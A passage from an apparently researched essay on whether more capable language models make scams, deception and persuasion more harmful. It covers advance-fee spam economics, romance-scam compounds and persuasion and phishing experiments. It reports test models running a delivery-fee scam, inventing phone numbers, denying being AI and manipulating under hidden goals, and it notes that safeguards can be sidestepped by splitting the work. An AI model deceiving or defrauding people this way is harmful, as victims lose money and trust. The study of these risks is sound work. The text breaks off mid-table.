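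Imitation is compatible with Herley's model, because scammers could copy whatever worked without knowing why it did. But that requires the crude emails to have worked, and nobody has shown that they did. The model also partly predicts the point about poor scammers, because someone without savings has to filter out unlikely victims more strictly than a rich competitor would. Herley calculates that a scammer who spends $20 on each person and finds one victim in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of finding none in his first thousand attempts, by which time he has lost $20,000.

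The two explanations differ most clearly on how better writing alone would affect profits. If crude emails come from people who can't write better ones, a language model that only drafts the first email should raise their profits. In Herley's model, it would lower their profits, because more people would write back and somebody would still have to answer them. A scammer who uses a language model both to draft the first email and to answer replies does better under either explanation.

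Some scammers had turned to more plausible stories well before language models. The Appendix describes scams in which they break into an email account and send the owner's contacts a story based on the owner's life. This fits the model if friends are much more likely than strangers to send money, since a higher density of viable targets makes a believable story profitable even when labour is expensive.

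### How rarely people respond to spam

The best measurements of responses to bulk email come from a different kind of campaign. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where they could count the visitors.

Over 26 days the network sent 347,590,389 of these altered emails advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, and spam filters caught many of those. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

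Most of these buyers probably wanted what the emails advertised, so the figure is weak evidence about deception. Two other campaigns in the study, one with a postcard theme and the other with an April Fool theme, are better evidence because they were meant to get people to run a program that would add their computer to the network. One recipient in about 265,000 ran the harmless substitute in the postcard campaign, and one in about 178,000 did in the April Fool campaign. Those rates are roughly 50 to 70 times the pharmacy's, though running a program costs the victim nothing at the time.

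A pharmacy website can take orders without any staff, so unlike the advance-fee scammer, its owner loses nothing on visitors who don't buy. Herley gives spam as an example of an attack where the cost per attack is close to zero, so there is no reason to attack selectively. The cost of sending can still matter when so few people respond. Kanich and colleagues cite a market price of just under $80 per million emails, while the pharmacy campaign brought in about $8 per million. They suspect that the people who ran the network were also selling the drugs and so didn't pay that price. In the advance-fee example, $80 would be a tiny fraction of the $50,000 profit.

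Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and nobody should use them as estimates of d. But the rates are a reason to consider what happens if victims are much rarer than the example's 30 paying victims per million emails. Suppose only one person in a million is viable. At 20 cents per non-viable reply, the plausible email would then lose an average of $800 per million sent, while the absurd one would earn $500. Automation therefore changes the scammer's best choice only if it is cheap enough given how rare his victims are.

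### How cheap automated replies have become

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested ten language models on a small advance-fee scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, in which a seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. She told each model to get $70 for delivering patio furniture, or $35 now and $35 later if the buyer hesitated, but didn't use the word "scam". Each model also played the buyer, in four versions from credulous to guarded, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

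The buyer paid in 737 of them, or 61 per cent. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18, about 1.5 cents each. At that price, the plausible email would again come out ahead of the absurd one, by about $1,050 to $590, even with only one viable person in a million. Half of the successful conversations in the test were over by the third turn, and a real advance-fee correspondence would be longer. But even at a hundred times the cost, it would come to only $1.50, well below the $6.30 at which the plausible email overtakes the absurd one in the original example.

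The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and to pay a delivery fee if they got the assurances they needed, so the 61 per cent does not estimate how many people would pay. Squire was testing whether the models would run the scam, not how persuasive they were. Eight of the ten models tested played the seller in almost every conversation, while Grok refused every time and Muse often warned the buyer. In the 1,004 conversations where a model played the seller, the three less suspicious kinds of buyer paid 87 to 92 per cent of the time, and the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real, findable person, paid 21 per cent of the time.

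Some models got past the guarded buyer by inventing that person. Kimi, a Chinese model, made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. This took little ability, since a fixed script could have included a name and number from the start. The offer to split the payment, which won over most of the cautious buyers, was already in the instructions. A capable model is probably more useful in a longer fraud, where victims make requests the scammer hasn't planned for. In one of the Spanish cases, a suspicious woman wrote to a local magistrate, but the swindlers intercepted her letter and had the "chaplain" answer it.

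Real scammers also now appear to automate some of their replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to Telegram, where human workers and automated messages took over. A "mentor" eventually pressed him to pay invented fees, such as a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit.

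The chatbot handled the first replies, and the network saved most of its human labour for the men who continued. Many who would never pay presumably dropped out before then, so this was a cheaper way to sort people than sending an absurd email. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify it. OpenAI also considers the targeted advertisements a key reason people responded, and describes the mixture of manual and automated work as unusual for a scam.

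Automation has not replaced the workers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages while still advertising for human "chatters", in an industry that often relies on forced labour. The quality of the bots may not be what holds automation back. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a romance-scam test in which 46 per cent of people installed a dubious app at a bot's request, compared with 18 per cent at a human's.

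Loss statistics can't yet show how common automated replies are. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to FBI figures reported in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). That is about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in online crime losses that the FBI recorded that year. The AI-related category covers much more than automated replies, but it may also miss many cases, because victims who don't realise they were writing to a bot have no reason to mention AI.

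### Fake victims as a defence

In Herley's model, fake victims who answer the scammer's emails reduce his profit by adding replies that lead nowhere. Volunteers known as scambaiters already did this by hand, mostly for sport, and Herley proposed doing it deliberately to make the fraud unprofitable. The tactic is weaker against a scammer who automates the correspondence, because each wasted exchange then costs him only a cent or two.

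*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on mule accounts, which are still scarce. Scammers often collect money through these bank accounts, whose owners pass it on, sometimes without knowing that it is stolen. A baiting agent, a program that poses as a victim, tries to keep the scammer talking until he reveals where to send the money. Someone can then report the account, and the scammer has to replace it. The paper models the contest as a game in which the scammer repeatedly updates his estimate of whether he is dealing with a real victim. He loses a payment if he gives up on a real victim too early, and he may lose an account if he trusts a baiting agent.

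An absurd email gives no protection against these agents, because they can pretend to believe anything. Suppose 500 of them answer whichever email the scammer sends in the original example, and each costs him a $100 account. At 20 cents per reply, profit falls from $59,900 to about $9,900 for the absurd email and from $118,000 to about $68,000 for the plausible one. The scammer then has even more reason to send the plausible email, unless he can learn to spot the agents during the conversation.

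In Satyam and colleagues' simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once baiting agents make up a large enough share of a scammer's contacts. When both sides improve at the same pace, the defenders come out ahead under the model's baseline assumptions. Whether that happens in practice depends largely on how quickly banks close the accounts the agents uncover and how cheaply scammers can open new ones.

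## Romance scams run from scripts by forced workers

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger courts or befriends someone online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The scam is more commonly called pig butchering, a name some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. Romance-baiting gangs spend far more time on each target than advance-fee scammers, who try to spend as little as possible on people who reply. The gangs can still profit because victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and many of the workers are captives. The United Nations has estimated that compounds in Southeast Asia hold more than 200,000 people, according to Fortune's *Pig butchering crypto scams nab over $75 billion* (2024).

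*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the work. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found many of them through charities and survivor networks, so the sample probably has too many people who escaped and too few who work willingly. A separate leak supports the general picture. Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound* describes how a worker still inside a compound sent WIRED dozens of guides and scripts and recordings of the office's internal chats.

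### Three stages and who works on them

Gressel and colleagues call the stages Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the Hook stage, workers contact strangers in bulk, through dating profiles or texts that seem to have gone to a wrong number. Within the first few conversations, they have to find out each person's job, family situation, daily routine and experience of investing. Their team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Herley thought that an absurd story did this sorting for advance-fee scammers, but here workers do it by talking to people.

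In the Line stage, workers build trust by messaging the target every day, sharing an invented life story and gradually mentioning their own success as investors. If the target insists on a video call, workers may arrange a short one using a stand-in or face-swapping software.

Senior staff take over for the Sinker stage. They move the victim to a fake investment site that displays large profits, and often let them withdraw a little money to convince them that it works. Then they press for bigger deposits. If the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account.

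In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff, or roughly 260, worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims sketched, and staffing data that the division's personnel staff confirmed. Their abstract applies the 87 per cent figure to scam labour in general, but one division is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

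### Simple tools and skilled conversation

The technology was cheap. A Chinese trafficking victim held in Cambodia told the researchers that, according to a team leader, a copy of an investment site with its source code cost a little over $200. Some gangs built their own sites. Identities for opening social media accounts cost $70 to $100 each.

Much of the conversation in these scams came from scripts. A Malaysian survivor said that workers only had to copy and paste prepared dialogues, but added that they "also received extensive training" in personality types and in giving the target emotional support. The scripts let managers put inexperienced people to work quickly, but someone still had to choose the right passage, notice when a target was upset and answer anything the script didn't cover.

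The invented characters reduced the number of such questions. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about it. Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist for much the same reason. But ELIZA's role only had to excuse odd replies for one session, while the survivor's character had to remain believable for weeks to a man who might ask about her weekend, her family or why she never wanted to meet.

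Romance-baiting therefore shows that successful deception at scale required little machine capability, but not that it required little capability overall. Before language models, no program could have kept up a courtship for two months, so the gangs had people do it, often by force. Ashley Madison's bots could stop talking once a man had paid, but a romance-baiting worker still has most of her work to do when the target first trusts her.

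The case also gives some reason to doubt the moderate claim that more capability adds little harm. Most of the staff in the Myanmar division were there to hold conversations, which suggests that conversation was a major limit on how many victims the division could handle. Software that could hold those conversations might remove that limit, although the division would still need senior staff, money launderers and a supply of accounts.

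### How much money the scams move

Gressel and colleagues write that criminals have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The number comes from *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (Griffin and Mei, 2024), which measures something slightly different.

Griffin and Mei, finance researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, started with cryptocurrency addresses to which victims had reported sending money. The 3,256 addresses on Ethereum, the network that carried most of the money, had received $5.8 billion. The researchers traced the money to deposit accounts at exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency and convert it to ordinary money. They kept the accounts that had received more than $100,000, since scammers are unlikely to send that much back to a victim, and added others that seemed to have the same owners. Between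 January 2020 and February 2024, these accounts received $75.3 billion.

That total measures money moved, not all of which was necessarily stolen. The blog post *More on Pig Butchering* (2024) criticises a Time article for reporting it as the amount scammers had probably stolen, and notes that it includes some double-counting, because a gang may move the same money from one exchange to another. Griffin and Mei accept that some of the flow may belong to related criminal networks, but still consider $75.3 billion a conservative figure. They traced $15.2 billion of the money, sent in over 1.25 million transfers averaging more than $12,000, back to five exchanges that Western customers commonly use. This amount is probably closer to what Western victims paid.

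In a later version of the paper, Griffin and Mei estimate the flow at $27.8 billion a year for 2021 to 2023, or from $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion depending on how strictly they trace it. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found only $4.6 billion for all kinds of crypto scam in 2023. It mostly counts payments into addresses it has already linked to crime, so its figure is almost certainly too low. Both sources may have a commercial interest in the subject, since Griffin owns a firm that investigates financial fraud and Chainalysis sells its services to exchanges. The true amount is uncertain by a factor of several, but even the lowest estimate is billions of dollars a year.

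### How compounds use language models

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve the tone of rough drafts, translate messages, and write replies to a victim's recent messages. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35 per cent of the interviewees described anything closer to automation, such as trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

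Nobody reported a model that ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than using a model. How much a model helps these compounds therefore depends partly on the price of forced labour. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as models become cheaper and police raids make compounds harder to run. But they expect people to keep handling the extraction, because gangs trust only their most skilled staff with a victim who is about to pay.

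*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines commercial software that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One product, KT Smart Translation, covers more than 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps a worker pose as someone in a technical profession. Another, SCRM Champion, manages conversations on 15 platforms, drafts automatic replies and keeps records so that one scammer can hand a target to the next. A third, CloudSeven, lets managers watch workers' screens. Most of this evidence comes from the products' code, websites and advertisements, so it shows what scammers could do with the software but not how often they used each feature.

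Capability matters most clearly in translation. A worker who doesn't know Polish can paste a prepared message in it but can't read the reply. Automatic translation lets gangs use workers regardless of the languages they speak and target people almost anywhere. This doesn't take an especially advanced model, since Google Translate is one of the services built into KT.

The Associated Press's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes one forced worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. There he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. At 100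 new people a day, he could have talked to only about 3,000 of them, so most presumably got little more than an opening message. The software let him contact far more people than he had time to talk to.

### A seven-day test of trust

To find out whether a model could take over the trust-building stage, Gressel and colleagues ran the romance-scam test that Gaetano reported. They told volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other a language model, but the volunteers didn't know this. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

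Both partners followed plans adapted from scammers' playbooks, without the romance. The artificial partner used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries. Other software delayed the artificial partner's replies, broke long messages into short ones, added typing errors and started a new conversation after a long silence. As in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, the designers had to hide traits that would have revealed it was a model.

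Volunteers trusted the model more overall than they trusted the human partners (p = 0.007). The model also scored higher for emotional trust and sense of connection, but its lead on perceived reliability was not statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. About ten volunteers (46 per cent) complied with the model's request, and four (18 per cent) complied with the human partner's.

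Some volunteers briefly suspected the model, usually because its replies seemed so knowledgeable. One asked whether her partner was using AI and believed the denial. When the model forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. Yet once the researchers revealed that one partner had been artificial, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also fits Levine's truth-default theory, because the volunteers had had little reason to look for signs of a machine until then.

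The human partners were recruits from the first author's university who had six hours of training and took part as a work duty. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better, because they have months of practice and face punishment for failure. The experiment therefore compares a model with beginners, and doesn't show that the model would outperform the workers it might replace.

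The compliance figures are weaker evidence than the trust scores. The apps were harmless, so volunteers risked almost nothing by installing one, whereas a scam victim hands over savings. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity tool, and some volunteers may simply have wanted the tool more. With so few volunteers, the statistical significance of the gap depends on how many complied with both partners. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the model, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If only three of them did, the figure would be 7 per cent, above the usual cut-off of 5.

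It's also unclear what the volunteers were responding to. They sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the model, and several praised it as attentive and a good listener. They may have been responding less to clever writing than to a partner that always answered and asked another question. A less capable model that did this might have performed nearly as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

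Existing content filters missed such conversations in a separate test, because nearly everything in them looks like ordinary friendliness.

### Attempts to automate the whole scam

In a December 2026 experiment, Francis, Bright and Gallacher tested whether weaker and stronger models could carry out a scam, but not whether anyone would believe them. For *Cheap Date?* (2026), they built an imitation online world with a dating site, a social network and email. They gave each of 19 models ten attempts to get from a first contact to an email asking for a bank transfer, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). The simulated targets were programmed to go along with everything.

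Only 21 of the 190 attempts got that far, and all 21 used open models, which anyone can download and run. The smallest models couldn't finish the task. The most advanced closed models generally stopped earlier, which Francis, Bright and Gallacher attribute to the models' safety features. A model needed enough ability to work through several websites, but beyond that its developer's safeguards mattered more than any further ability, so success didn't rise steadily with capability.

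The safeguards may protect people less than this suggests. The researchers didn't try to get around them, as a criminal would. Gressel and colleagues also had no trouble getting two closed models to befriend people under false identities, because money never came up before a person took over or the study ended. Compounds already divide the work at the point where money comes up, so a gang could use a closed model for the weeks of friendly conversation and have its senior staff ask for the money.

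The experiment seems to contradict the insiders on cost. A completed attempt cost about 20 cents, and Francis, Bright and Gallacher estimate that a capable open model could cut a scammer's costs by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. But the insiders were speaking one or two years earlier, about paid access to commercial models. Their victims also took weeks to persuade, while a simulated target that agrees to everything needs very few messages. Much longer conversations would raise the model's cost, but the saving is large enough that the model could probably still cost less than human labour.

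Gangs still behave as if they need workers. Associated Press reports that satellite images show at least 25 compounds built in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. In its *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), Ari Redbord of the cryptocurrency analysis company TRM Labs says that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore", but he is describing where he thinks the industry is heading.

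Scammers elsewhere have already automated much of the conversation. In September 2026 KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported Anthropic's finding that scammers had created dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. As with Ashley Madison, the operators owned the platform, but their bots could do more than send greetings. It is unclear whether a compound ran the apps or how much users lost.

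## Experiments on whether more capable models deceive and persuade better

Testing the moderate claim requires giving weaker and stronger tools the same task, and the operators in the cases described so far left no record of doing this. Researchers have since compared language models this way, in some experiments with tens of thousands of people. Most of these experiments measure persuasion, because asking people whether they support a policy is easier and more ethical than trying to defraud them. Trials with mock phishing emails come closer to measuring deception but are much smaller.

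### Model size and attitude change

The largest persuasion experiment is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move each person towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

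The models covered more than four orders of magnitude of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training. Across all of them, a tenfold increase in compute went with 1.59 more points of attitude change. The relation is logarithmic:

added attitude change ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in compute)

The formula predicts about 3.2 extra points for a hundredfold increase in compute, which is two tenfold steps. That would raise the average frontier model in the study (one of the most advanced at the time) from 10.6 points to about 13.8, an increase of 30 per cent. Persuasion therefore rises slowly with compute, though the same slope adds up to more than 6 points across the whole range of models.

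The prediction depends heavily on which models are included. The researchers gave one group of openly available models the same conversational training, so the models differed mainly in size. In this group, each tenfold increase raised persuasion by 1.83 points, or 3.7 points for a hundredfold increase. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.18 to a gain of 1.85. For these models, the effect of a hundredfold increase could be anywhere between lowering persuasion by 2.4 points and raising it by 3.7. The evidence is therefore weakest for the group that includes the most advanced models, from which the extrapolation has to start.

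Another reason to distrust it is that OpenAI and xAI don't publish the compute behind their models, so those figures are outside estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that there may be psychological limits on how far any conversation can change people's minds, and that new kinds of model might gain more from size than current ones do.

Compute also doesn't account for much of what makes one model more persuasive than another. The study included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which are thought to be the same size. The newer one moved people 3.5 points further. By the formula, getting that gain from size alone would take about 160 times as much compute. The newer GPT-4o also moved people further than xAI's Grok-3 did (11.8 points versus 9.1), although Grok-3 probably had about 12 times its training compute. The two versions of GPT-4o differed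 in their post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text.

Size is therefore a poor guide to persuasiveness among the leading models. This doesn't show that capability is also a poor guide, because post-training changes what a model can do as well. Anyone who reads the study as support for the moderate claim has to explain why a 3.5-point improvement between two versions of one product doesn't count as an improvement in capability.

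### Training a small model to persuade

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. To build it, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

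This added 2.3 points to the openly available models' starting average of 7.3. The smallest, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger and more expensive to run.

But a reward model chose the small model's replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations in which people recorded their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with little computing power could use the technique to build highly persuasive systems. That risk depends on whether a smaller reward model would choose replies nearly as well, and on whether such groups could get the data.

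The same technique added only 0.6 points to commercial models, possibly because their replies vary less and so give the reward model less to choose from. Persuasion training therefore narrowed the gap between small and large models.

It is less clear which kind of training works. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it would comply. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer stronger arguments to weaker ones. In a test on 835 Americans, imitation raised the average attitude change by 73 per cent, while the final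 stage made no detectable difference.

GPT-4 did no better than neutral text in that test, so the small model seems to have beaten a much larger one. This is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points. The comparison between training stages is more reliable, because the starting model is the same and only its training changes. Both studies found that an 8-billion-parameter model can become considerably more persuasive without getting bigger.

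### Dense facts and falling accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence changed attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and other techniques from psychology worked less well than facts and evidence, and some worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added 0.4 points on average and never as much as one point, far less than one might expect from the publicity about microtargeting.

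The best predictor of persuasion was how many checkable claims the model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When that model was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate too. For all the successful techniques combined, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false or dubious claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

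The falsehoods may not have contributed to the persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government institute that led the study, suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive determined lying could be.

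### Newer models and longer conversations

In two later papers, capability appears to matter more. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), seven models from 2025 argued with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. On immigration, a conversation with a model raised support for the policy it argued for by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment with a similar design had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older model, Claude 3.5, and campaign advertisements.

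The change suggests that newer models persuade better, as Chen, Kalla and Le conclude. But they didn't run the older model alongside the newer ones, so differences between the two experiments could explain some of the change. More capable models also weren't always more persuasive. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a hard test of expert knowledge. Instructing the models to use facts slightly improved Claude's results but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

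The length of the exchange may matter more. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to change the opinion of another model, which gave its position on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far the average position moved after one message and after three rounds.

| Persuading model | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.42 |
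| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The strongest model gained 0.19 more than the small Llama with one message and 0.85 more after three rounds. If people respond in the same way, capability matters little for a bot that sends one message and much more for a scammer who has to sustain a courtship. But model size again explains only part of the difference, since the larger Llama did hardly any better than the smaller one.

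The experiment's main weakness is that the audience was also a small Llama model. The result changes considerably with a different audience. When Qwen was the audience, DeepSeek-R1's lead over a 3-billion-parameter model grew only from 0.10 to 0.26 as the exchange got longer. Cheng and You had 45 people check that the Llama audience's changes of opinion looked reasonable, but this doesn't show how much a person's opinion would change.

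The evidence from people is more limited. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points more than a written message from it did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Conversation may therefore add more to the larger model's persuasiveness, but the two figures are close and come from separate experiments.

### Frontier models against skilled people

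Most earlier studies compared models with ordinary internet users, who have little practice at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against more skilled persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 online workers. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

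The table gives the approximate attitude change for each group, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater or online worker was reliably better than the AI average.

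The models' lead came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it take as long to reply as a person would, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

This result can support either side of the argument about capability. Any language model writes faster than a person, so a weak one might keep much of the advantage. But being as persuasive per word as world-class debaters takes considerable ability, and no script could do it. The experiment included no weak model, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage one would keep.

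In a test with real money, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and AI models each asked people to donate to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. Someone running a fake charity might get a similar result, although people may ask harder questions of an unknown charity than of a famous one.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared a frontier model with fixed text, which is close to comparing a capable model with a script. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered choices about public policy, investment or health supplements. A control group turned over cards that made one option look better. Everyone else talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In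 half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information.

The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched to the option the cards or the model favoured. The last column is an odds ratio, which is the odds of switching after talking to the manipulative model divided by the odds of switching after reading the cards.

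| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.4 |

On policy and investment, the model clearly beat cards with fixed text. On health it did so only when instructed to manipulate, partly because the health cards worked unusually well. They contained reviews supposedly written by focus-group members, which Akbulut and colleagues think people may have found more convincing than summaries of analysts' views. More persuasive fixed text therefore removed most of the model's advantage on health.

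The effect on behaviour was smaller. In the investment studies, 62 per cent of people who talked to the manipulative model staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, the manipulative model had no significant effect on donations.

Manipulation seems to have added little outside the health studies. On policy, 30 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, and 9 per cent when it wasn't, but it changed about as many minds either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. The percentages are rough because another language model identified the techniques, and it agreed poorly with people on borderline cases.

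These studies tested only one model, so they can't show whether a weaker one would have done as well. People who talked to Gemini had to exchange at least five messages with it, while the control group read six short cards, so some of the difference may come from the extra time and attention. King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

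### From persuasion to deception

People can change their opinions without coming to believe anything false, so these experiments are only partial evidence about deception. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the models' false claims, but an attitude score doesn't show whether anyone believed those claims. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, but their main measures also count people who changed their minds for good reasons.

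Many deceivers can't use the technique that worked best in these experiments, which was to pack a message with checkable facts. A scammer posing as a girlfriend on a dating site would look odd listing 25 of them. In the seven-day trust experiment, volunteers praised the artificial partner for listening well, and a model that is good at presenting evidence won't necessarily be good at listening.

Political persuasion also meets resistance that a deceiver tries to avoid. People already have opinions and can see that someone is trying to change them, whereas Ashley Madison's customers were already hoping for a message. Capability could therefore matter less for deception than for persuasion, as long as nobody becomes suspicious. It could matter more once a victim starts asking questions, but these experiments don't cover that.

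A technique could also raise the average shift in people's views without producing more victims of fraud. A shift of four points on a 100-point scale may mean that many people moved slightly, whereas a fraudster needs to convince a few people completely.

One result from DeepMind's policy studies does bear directly on deception. Participants rated how balanced and objective the chatbot's perspective was. The average was 3.7 out of 5 for the model with a hidden goal and 3.5 for the one told to manipulate. Both had argued for one side throughout, so apparently many participants wrongly thought the chatbot was impartial.

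### Phishing trials

A phishing email impersonates a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a link or give away information. People who click have usually believed something false, so phishing trials measure deception more directly. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers split participants into four groups of about 25 and counted how many clicked.

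| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
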